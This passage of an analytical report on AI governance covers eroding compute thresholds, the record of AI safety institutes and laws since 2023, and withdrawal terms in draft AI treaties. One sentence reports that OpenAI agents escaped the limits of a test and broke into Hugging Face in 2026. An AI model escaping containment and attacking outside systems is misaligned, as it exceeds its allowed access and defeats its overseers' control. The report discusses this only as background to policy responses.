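With $g=3$, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the requirement after five years is about $4\times10^{23}$, less than half a percent of the licence threshold.

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to classify images at a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year.

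| Estimate | Yearly gain $g$ | Computation needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Image models, 16-month halving | 1.7 | $7\times10^{24}$ |
| Language models, slow end of range | 1.8 | $5\times10^{24}$ |
| Language models, central estimate | 2.8 | $6\times10^{23}$ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | $1\times10^{23}$ |
| Language models, fast end of range | 5.3 | $2\times10^{22}$ |

Even at the slowest rate, the requirement falls to less than a tenth of the threshold. A legislature could set the threshold lower from the start, but this would delay the problem only for a limited time. If the dangerous model initially needs ten times the threshold, its requirement falls below the threshold after $\ln 10/\ln g$ years, or about two years when $g=3$.

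Past rates of algorithmic progress may not hold under a treaty, because they come from a period of almost unrestricted research. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research as well as training, and some evidence suggests that a cap on computation would itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Progress might therefore be much slower if only small models were trained.

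A fixed threshold would still weaken if efficiency improved more slowly. If the treaty cut $g$ from 3 to 1.5, the requirement after five years would be about $1.3\times10^{25}$, still well below the licence level. Even an improvement of about 15% a year would halve the requirement in five years. Research would also be harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre, since a useful idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

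The alternative is to keep lowering the threshold. The European Commission can amend the $10^{25}$ figure in the European Union's AI Act without a new law, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rule, which means more inspections to pay for and more companies with a reason to oppose the next reduction. A regulator with a shrinking budget might not be able to enforce a threshold that kept pace with the technology.

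### Signs of weakening

Gray could compare organisations by their members' trade, but an AI inspectorate would have no such yearly measure of its success. A body judging whether protection was weakening would have to examine the inspectorate's work directly.

| Mechanism | Early signs |
|---|---|
| Capture | Companies write more of their own safety assessments; managers overrule technical staff after complaints from companies; more officials leave for jobs in the industry |
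| Hollowing | Senior posts stay empty; inspections fall relative to the number of sites; members pay their dues late |
| Drift | Models below the threshold match the abilities it was meant to control; attempts to revise the threshold fail |

Any of these signs can mislead. For example, the number of inspections may fall because remote monitoring has replaced visits. Officials who want to look effective can also do many easy inspections and avoid the difficult ones.

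Covert tests are harder to manipulate. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The checkpoints had staff, equipment and a budget, and passengers probably had little reason to think they were failing. An AI inspectorate could ask a cooperating data centre to run a harmless job that looked like forbidden training, then see whether its own inspectors noticed. Repeated tests would give a rough estimate of the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat, although a government hiding a real project would probably take more care than the testers.

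## What has happened to AI governance bodies since 2023

Governments founded the first public bodies for advanced AI in late 2023. Three years is too short for a survival study, but most of these bodies have already been through a change of government, and some show early signs of hollowing out. The table also includes laws, a treaty and voluntary promises, because AI has few agencies and these measures serve many of the functions that agencies serve in other fields.

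| Arrangement | Start and legal basis | First change of government | Existence | Mandate | Budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023, presidential order | January 2025 | Revoked | Ended | None of its own | Reporting duty ended |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023, Commerce Department | January 2025 | Continues under its third name | Less safety, more competitiveness | $10–15 million a year | Advisory; publishing stopped in June 2026 |
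| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023, government department | July 2024 | Continues, renamed once | Narrowed to security | Extra £120 million in 2026 | Advisory, with more influence |
| International network of institutes | May 2024, joint statement | January 2025 (US) | Continues, renamed once | Shared testing methods | None of its own | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2024, EU regulation | December 2024, same Commission president | In force | Some duties postponed | Within the Commission's | Enforcement against model developers since August 2026 |
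| Council of Europe convention | September 2024, treaty | January 2025 (US) | Takes effect after five ratifications | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | None for enforcement | Left to each state |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024, state statute | None | Replaced in May 2026 | Cut back to notices | None of its own | Never took effect |
| California frontier AI law | September 2025, state statute | Due January 2027 | In force | Safety plans and incident reports | None of its own | Fines |
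| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023, company policy | Not applicable | Continues in a third version | Pledge to pause dropped | The company's | None outside the company |
| White House Accord | September 2026, voluntary | None yet | Continues | Internal controls and audits | None | None |
| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026, announced after a summit | None yet | Continues | Talks and an incident channel | None | None |

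### An American order and the institute that outlived it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above $10^{26}$ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump could revoke the order without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

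The AI Safety Institute survived the order. The Commerce Department had founded it in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their dangers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same, since it would still test models and make voluntary agreements with developers. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a bigger change, because the center's new tasks included looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation. Both accounts can be right if the center kept its methods but changed its priorities.

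Lewis would have counted the center as alive, since it kept its place in government and most of its functions. The center outlasted the legal text, which is the reverse of the usual American pattern of laws outlasting the agencies that enforce them. Its staff had rare skills and working relationships with AI companies, which a new administration could use for its own purposes. This fits well with Keohane's reasoning about sunk costs.

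The center suffered further setbacks in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center still had no permanent head in November, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the center more money and prominence, but critics feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings.

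The center has about \$10 million a year in ordinary funding, or about \$15 million in 2026 counting half of a two-year loan. The British institute has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on the figure used.

The center's third name is less informative than its second. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows from the order's text that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so it does not mean superintelligence as researchers use the word. The Pentagon's AI office also changed its name, and Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes continue unchanged.

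The center had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI in 2026, which is a stronger sign of its position. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested a model days before the model went offline, but Transformer concludes that those tests had little effect. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The United States can therefore use export law to stop a company from offering a model, but the government's best technical staff don't control when officials do so.

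In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After this and other incidents, Trump set up a separate Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the Force's charter gives it 120 days to make recommendations, though its work could continue or pass to another body. Lewis found temporary agencies especially likely to end, so the Force may do useful work but is not a reliable source of lasting protection.

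### Britain's institute gains from the same incidents

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in November 2023 without a statute or any power to regulate, but it has done much better. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit but kept the work most relevant to a catastrophe.

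The institute's standing has risen further since Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on an AI compact. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

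The institute also seems to have survived a reorganisation of the kind that ended Britain's energy department. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a September 2026 letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a combined department for business, innovation, science and trade.

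That letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asks whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, and the question shows how little of that had happened two years later. The institute still needs the companies' cooperation to test their models before release, and it may also need the American government's goodwill. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute began testing the latest models in October after working with both the developers and the US government.

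Some early signs of capture are also present. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest. A separate national programme on AI and biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). A government that depends on companies' gifts is less free to oppose them, though none of this shows that companies have influenced the institute's findings.

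### Agreements between governments

In Seoul in May 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. It first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election. The network has no treaty, secretariat or budget, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data would not include it. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. It continues because its work on testing methods costs little and threatens no government, which is also why the technical organisations of 1914 survived so well.

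The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications. It does not cover national security, and governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Even in full force, it would do little to prevent a dangerous training run. The Biden administration's signature may also have little value, since the United States is already leaving the Council's anti-corruption group.

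American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office. The two governments announced a new dialogue after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is the closest entry in the table to the two-power agreement that an AI treaty would require, but it sets no limits on either country. The incident channel could still help each side check its assumptions about the other, which the Soviet biological weapons scientists had no way to do.

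### A European law that lawmakers postponed in part

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest legal basis of any arrangement in the table. It applies directly in all 27 member states, and changing it requires votes by both the European Parliament and the member governments. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start on different dates.

Lawmakers then postponed some of those dates through an amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices, moved to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. These duties are important to the people affected but have little to do with an irreversible catastrophe.

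The Omnibus did not change the timetable for the separate rules on developers of the most capable general models. These rules have applied since August 2025 and require developers to assess and reduce severe risks. On 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. These powers took effect despite two years of lobbying and a change in the composition of the Parliament.

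The postponement is still a bad sign. Companies that delayed preparing for August 2026 turned out to be right to wait, and companies will remember this when the next deadline approaches. But Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, so a law that lawmakers can adjust may be less likely to be repealed.

### State laws under federal pressure

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have passed their own AI laws. They passed 131 in 2025 alone, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

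Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, from which Trump had dismissed both Democrats, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the past year's main moves was a statute.

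Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before the Act took effect. The Act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The legislature postponed it in 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department later sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. Polis had also signed the original, so the Act ended without a change of government in the state. Federal pressure probably contributed, but the first postponement came before the lawsuits, which suggests that opposition within Colorado also mattered.

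The next Congress will be friendlier to state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

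From January 2027, different parties will control Congress and the White House. Agencies in Lewis's data ended less often under divided government, so existing AI bodies should be somewhat safer from abolition. But divided government also makes it harder to pass a law giving a federal regulator a secure legal basis. Some proposals would override state laws for three years while Congress works out a national approach. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

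### What became of voluntary promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

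Competition was enough to end Anthropic's pledge after 29 months, without an election, a slump or a new chief executive. This fits the modelling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead gives the least protection when the race is closest. The policy itself continues, and Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports under it.

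In July 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 takes a similar approach under a president with very different views. Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

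The Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. Without penalties or inspectors, a breach might leave no public trace, in which case nobody could tell what year the accord had stopped working.

### Whether a legal basis made a difference

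The AI sample is too small to show whether statutes protect AI bodies as they seem to have protected older American agencies, and every type of legal basis has at least one clear loss. Among the statutes, Colorado's ended before it took effect and some duties under Europe's were delayed, while California's is in force. Among the arrangements that rest on executive authority, the British institute grew, but Trump revoked the order and weakened the American institute. Among the voluntary arrangements, Anthropic's pledge is gone, but the network continues.

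These cases differ most clearly in how much warning people had. The executive order ended in a day, and a company dropped its pause pledge by publishing a new document. Colorado's law fell after two years of argument, a postponement and a vote, and the Omnibus went through months of public debate. For a body that has issued a safety declaration, a few months of warning could matter more than a slightly lower hazard rate, because governments could use the time to arrange a replacement.

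The sample is too small to establish much about how often AI governance bodies end. Excluding the Council of Europe convention and the two arrangements from September 2026, which are too new, the other eight had accumulated a combined 18.6 years or so of operation by December 2026, counting laws from their adoption or entry into force. Two of the eight had ended, the executive order and Colorado's act. That gives a rough rate of 11% a year, but with only two endings the 95% range runs from about 1% to 39%, which easily includes Lewis's 3.9% for American agencies.

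Weakening has been more common than ending. Adding the ban on the American center's reports, the European postponement and Anthropic's dropped pledge to the outright endings gives five events in about 17 years, or 29% a year, with a range of roughly 10% to 69%. Someone who thinks the European postponement hardly matters for catastrophic risk would count four events, which is still twice the number of outright endings.

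Lewis's later model shows how little the survival of the two institutes proves so far. It gives a small office under executive authority a chance of lasting three years of

$$S(3)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 3-2.26}{1.39}\right)\approx 80\%$$

Four out of five such offices would therefore still exist at the institutes' present age, so surviving this long would usually not distinguish a sturdy office from a fragile one. An office that has reached three years has about a 61% chance of reaching ten, which is its original 49% chance divided by the 80% chance of reaching three. The two institutes will turn five in late 2028, around the next American presidential election, and five is roughly the age at which offices in Carpenter and Lewis's data were most likely to be closed. The American data are only a rough guide, especially for the British institute, which answers to a different political system.

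The eight cases are also far from independent. Trump's election in 2024 led directly to the end of the executive order and the changes at the American institute, and his Justice Department sued over Colorado's law. So three of the five events share a political cause to some degree, and a different election result might have made AI bodies look much more durable. The list leaves out smaller institutes, such as those in Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have attracted less attention.

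None of these bodies has been through a severe economic crisis. They have existed only during an AI investment boom, when governments could support both safety testing and rapid growth. Changes of leader are better evidence, but the results are mixed. In the United States, a new party in power ended one arrangement and weakened another. In Britain, the new governing party kept what it inherited, and it agreed with the previous government that the institute was useful.

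### The case that these bodies have adapted

On a more favourable reading of the same three years, AI bodies have changed their names but kept doing the same work. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI thus had access to more companies under the new administration than under the opposing one that founded it.

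In March, the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, develop ways to assess AI tools (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). This gives other agencies a reason to defend the center. Organisational theorists would find the agreement less reassuring, because new tasks such as helping officials choose office software can keep a body open after its original purpose has faded.

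Some members of Congress support making the center permanent. A bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer also reports discussion of moving the center out of NIST or into another department, and describes it as sidelined but not under threat. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. If a company the center tests wants it to be stronger, the politics of AI oversight may differ from those of tobacco or toxic waste. But OpenAI may equally have asked because it prefers one federal tester it knows well to fifty state regulators.

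The favourable reading is most convincing for Britain. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their models in 2026 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Although the institute has no legal powers, it has changed what the world's leading developers know about their own products, and a prime minister now bases his foreign policy on its advice. The incidents of 2026 seem to have given it the kind of opportunity that the pandemic gave many international organisations.

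Testing prevents a catastrophe only if someone with the power to stop a model acts on the results. British ministers may take the results seriously, but they have no AI law to enforce, and most of the developers are American. US officials had the power to stop a model but made little use of the tests. The European Commission has technical staff and legal powers, but it gained those powers only in August 2026, so their value in a confrontation with a leading developer is still unknown.

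The British institute has also operated only in favourable conditions. Public fear of AI has grown throughout the institute's existence, and its money and influence grew most after a series of alarming incidents. A safety declaration would come when that fear was fading, and no AI body has yet had to defend its budget in those conditions.

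## Exit terms in proposed AI treaties

No government has signed a treaty that limits the training of AI systems, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. These drafts are evidence of what their drafters expected to go wrong, although they can't show how long a treaty would last in practice. Drafters have little reason to include inspection rules unless they expect cheating, or withdrawal rules unless they think a country might leave.

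### How ordinary agreements let states out

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), draws on a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, concluded between 1925 and 2004. At least two coders independently answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement (Koremenos 2009, *The Continent of International Law*).

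Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of the international agreements studied let a state withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a duty for a time while remaining a member. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones run for a fixed term.

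Some international agreements are much harder to leave than others. Huikuri (2023) gives three examples. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Members of the Paris Agreement had to stay for three years and then give 12 months' notice. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

Drafters could also leave out an exit clause. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even where withdrawal is allowed, a state must give a year's notice. An improper exit has no legal effect, so a state that stops complying is still a member and is in breach. Even so, the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states walked out of the World Health Organization, which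 had no exit clause. They later returned, agreed to treat the episode as a temporary absence and paid part of their missed dues. A similar settlement could not repair an AI treaty if a state had used its absence to build superintelligence.

### Whether an easy exit helps an agreement last

Koremenos argues that flexibility makes agreements sturdier. When governments cannot predict who will gain from an agreement, they may refuse to sign a permanent one, or sign it and break it later. A fixed term limits what each government can lose, which gives it a reason to comply until the next negotiation.

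Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their production to grow. A fixed term settled the argument because every country could accept the quotas for a few years. Governments changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Each agreement was temporary, but the cooperation lasted about 25 years. It ended after coffee prices had stabilised and the Cold War was over, which Koremenos counts as a success because the cooperation was no longer needed. An AI treaty that ended because the danger had passed would also be a success, although survival statistics would count it among the treaties that did not last.

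Koremenos's statistical tests show that governments choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain. In *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, Koremenos (2016) infers from theory, rather than from these tests, that agreements designed this way are broken less often. Debre and Dijkstra measured survival and found no detectable effect from withdrawal or amendment clauses.

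A fixed term may at least produce a treaty sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long for agreements without one. Governments bargain harder over terms they expect to be permanent. But negotiators may also prefer permanent agreements on the most difficult subjects, so the end date might not account for the whole difference. If AI is advancing quickly, though, having a treaty a year sooner could be worth losing several years at the end of it.

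The case against easy exit is that it weakens deterrence. A government caught preparing to break the rules can announce its withdrawal, leaving its rivals with less legal ground for punishing it. Members who expect others to leave also have less reason to dismantle their own chips. The problem is worse when countries that leave a treaty keep its benefits. A country that quits a trade agreement loses access to its partners' markets, but one that quits an AI treaty is still safer because of other countries' restraint.

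Treaties usually compromise by requiring a long notice period before withdrawal. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that the right to leave insures a state against changed circumstances, while the notice period makes it harder for others to exploit that right suddenly. The notice period protects the other members only if the departing state observes it.

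### A treaty that states can leave without becoming free

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a draft treaty with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for an international ban on superintelligence. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date, and a member may withdraw on the same grounds as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but must give 12 months' notice instead of three.

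During those 12 months, the departing state has duties that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't impose. It must help the treaty's international agency certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also transfer its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to agency-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

A state that withdraws from the organisation is, in effect, still subject to the ban. Members may still take "Protective Actions" under Article XII if there is credible evidence that a former member is working towards superintelligence. The book argues that governments should be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a rogue data centre by force. The Energy Charter Treaty's obligations continue to apply to a departing country for 20 years, while these would apply indefinitely.

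The drafters evidently expected a future government to want to leave, and did not trust a waiting period to stop it from building superintelligence. They relied on certification instead, but a state that wants to build dangerous AI will not surrender its chips first. Certification will therefore mostly work on states that are leaving for other reasons, such as the cost of inspections or a quarrel over sovereignty. For the rest, the treaty depends on the threat of force, which might deter a small country but would be much less believable against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

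### How much warning a notice period gives

Suppose a treaty requires $n$ months' notice and a state needs $b$ months to build a forbidden system once it starts. If the state gives notice and starts only when the notice period ends, the other members have a warning of

$$W=n+b$$

If it prepares secretly and gives no notice, and has already done $s$ months of the work when others find out, they have

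$$W=b-s$$

The figures below use the 12 months' notice in Article XV and assume a breakout time of six months. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured a breakout time for AI.

| What the departing state does | Warning for the other members |
|---|---|
| Gives notice and waits until it expires before starting | 12 + 6 = 18 months |
| Gives notice but starts work the same day | 6 months |
| Gives no notice, and others find out after four months of secret work | 6 − 4 = 2 months |
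| Finishes the system in secret | None |
| Gives notice, surrenders its chips and needs ten years to replace them | 12 + 120 = 132 months |

Doubling the notice period to 24 months would raise the first figure to 30 months and the last to 144, but would not help against a state that ignored it. A longer breakout time helps in every case except when the state finishes in secret. If $b$ were 12 months instead of six, discovery after four months of secret work would leave eight months to respond rather than two.

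A longer breakout time also gives inspectors more chances to find the project. Suppose they have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, and the other members need four months to stop it. With a breakout time of six months, inspectors have to find the project in the first two months, and their chance is $1-0.8^2$, or 36%. With a breakout time of 12 months, they have eight months to find it, and the chance rises to $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a project hidden well enough to escape two months of inspection is likely to escape the next few.

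A notice period can still give diplomats time to change a government's mind, as it did with North Korea in 1993. But it may also start the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent. If one leading power announces that it will leave in a year, its rival has good reason to begin preparing that day.

### Other drafts and their weak points

The later MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would be easier to join, because members could keep using their existing chips under monitoring. But access to those chips would keep the breakout time short, so the treaty would depend heavily on inspectors.

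*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. A government that disliked one decision could wait for the next audit, so it would have less reason to leave the treaty than under a general ban.

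The existing network of institutes has no such power, and the audits would also have scientific limits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Auditors who can't prove a model is safe or dangerous will struggle to defend an expensive pause against an angry government.

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let members revise the computing threshold, because their authors expect better algorithms to weaken it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want member states to meet at least once a year to do this, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. The starting thresholds range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. If experts who all want a treaty disagree this much, governments may spend most of the negotiation on a number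 they will soon have to change. They could first agree on how to change the number and set it later, much as coffee producers accepted quotas they knew were temporary.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year ban on the most powerful models. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it. They could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

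China's political system does not give regulators that kind of independence. Local officials, whose careers benefit from investment and growth, would also do much of the enforcement. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries. This changed when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed those governments. An AI treaty could similarly rely on competent central inspectors whose work foreigners can check. China's nuclear regulators are part of party-led ministries and already work with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

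The plan also does not address the risk that a whole country will defect until its second phase, after the treaty system is in place. China has reason to comply as long as it needs foreign chips, because other countries can threaten to withhold them. If it learns to make equivalent chips in large numbers, that threat disappears and its breakout time gets shorter, so a treaty that was stable when China signed it could become unstable even if its text stays the same. Members could compensate by offering benefits that grow over time, such as a share of the income from safe AI systems, but these would have to be worth more to China than the freedom to build its own systems.

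| Proposal | Main restriction | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty published with the book | Ban on superintelligence and on training above set limits | No end date |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on large training runs and some research | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a computing threshold | For each model, when it passes |
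| *A Narrow Path* | Ban on the most powerful models | After 20 years |

### Before a crisis or after one

These proposals all assume that governments will sign an agreement before AI causes a disaster. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks an agreement made that early would probably not last, because governments are still discovering how much AI matters to them. Each time a government realises that AI matters more than it thought, more senior politicians take over and reopen what their officials had agreed. Something similar happened to the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product safety and almost failed when AI became a major economic issue during the negotiations.

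Leicht expects lasting agreements to come after governments have suffered from not having them. Britain and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht recommends preparing short, narrow proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research institute Chatham House, similarly argues that the United States and China will not accept binding limits until inaction becomes too damaging. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2008 led to new rules for banks. But such opportunities soon pass as attention moves elsewhere and opponents regroup. The paper therefore recommends that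 governments write treaty frameworks now, agree on "red lines" in advance and give safety institutes formal duties in an emergency.

Both proposals involve drafting agreements before a crisis and signing them afterward, but they differ mainly in how much else to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues want institutions and monitoring equipment in place beforehand, because the responses they studied went better when governments could use what already existed. Leicht doubts that governments will build much before they feel the need.

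The American responses to the Hugging Face attack give Leicht's prediction some support. The voluntary accord, the temporary task force and the dialogue with China came quickly, and none restricts what a government may build. The attack may have been too small to show what would happen after a real disaster.

Waiting for a crisis fails if the first serious loss of control is irreversible. Crisis-driven governance therefore works only if smaller accidents happen first and governments recognise them as warnings.

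A crisis does not guarantee a durable agreement either. The naval treaty lasted 13 years, but the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, another of Leicht's models, in under three. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties made with overwhelming consensus are often fragile, while those made after intense disagreement have often proved durable. One possible reason is that opponents of a contested treaty raise their objections before it is signed, whereas opponents of a treaty signed in a panic raise theirs later, when people are less afraid.

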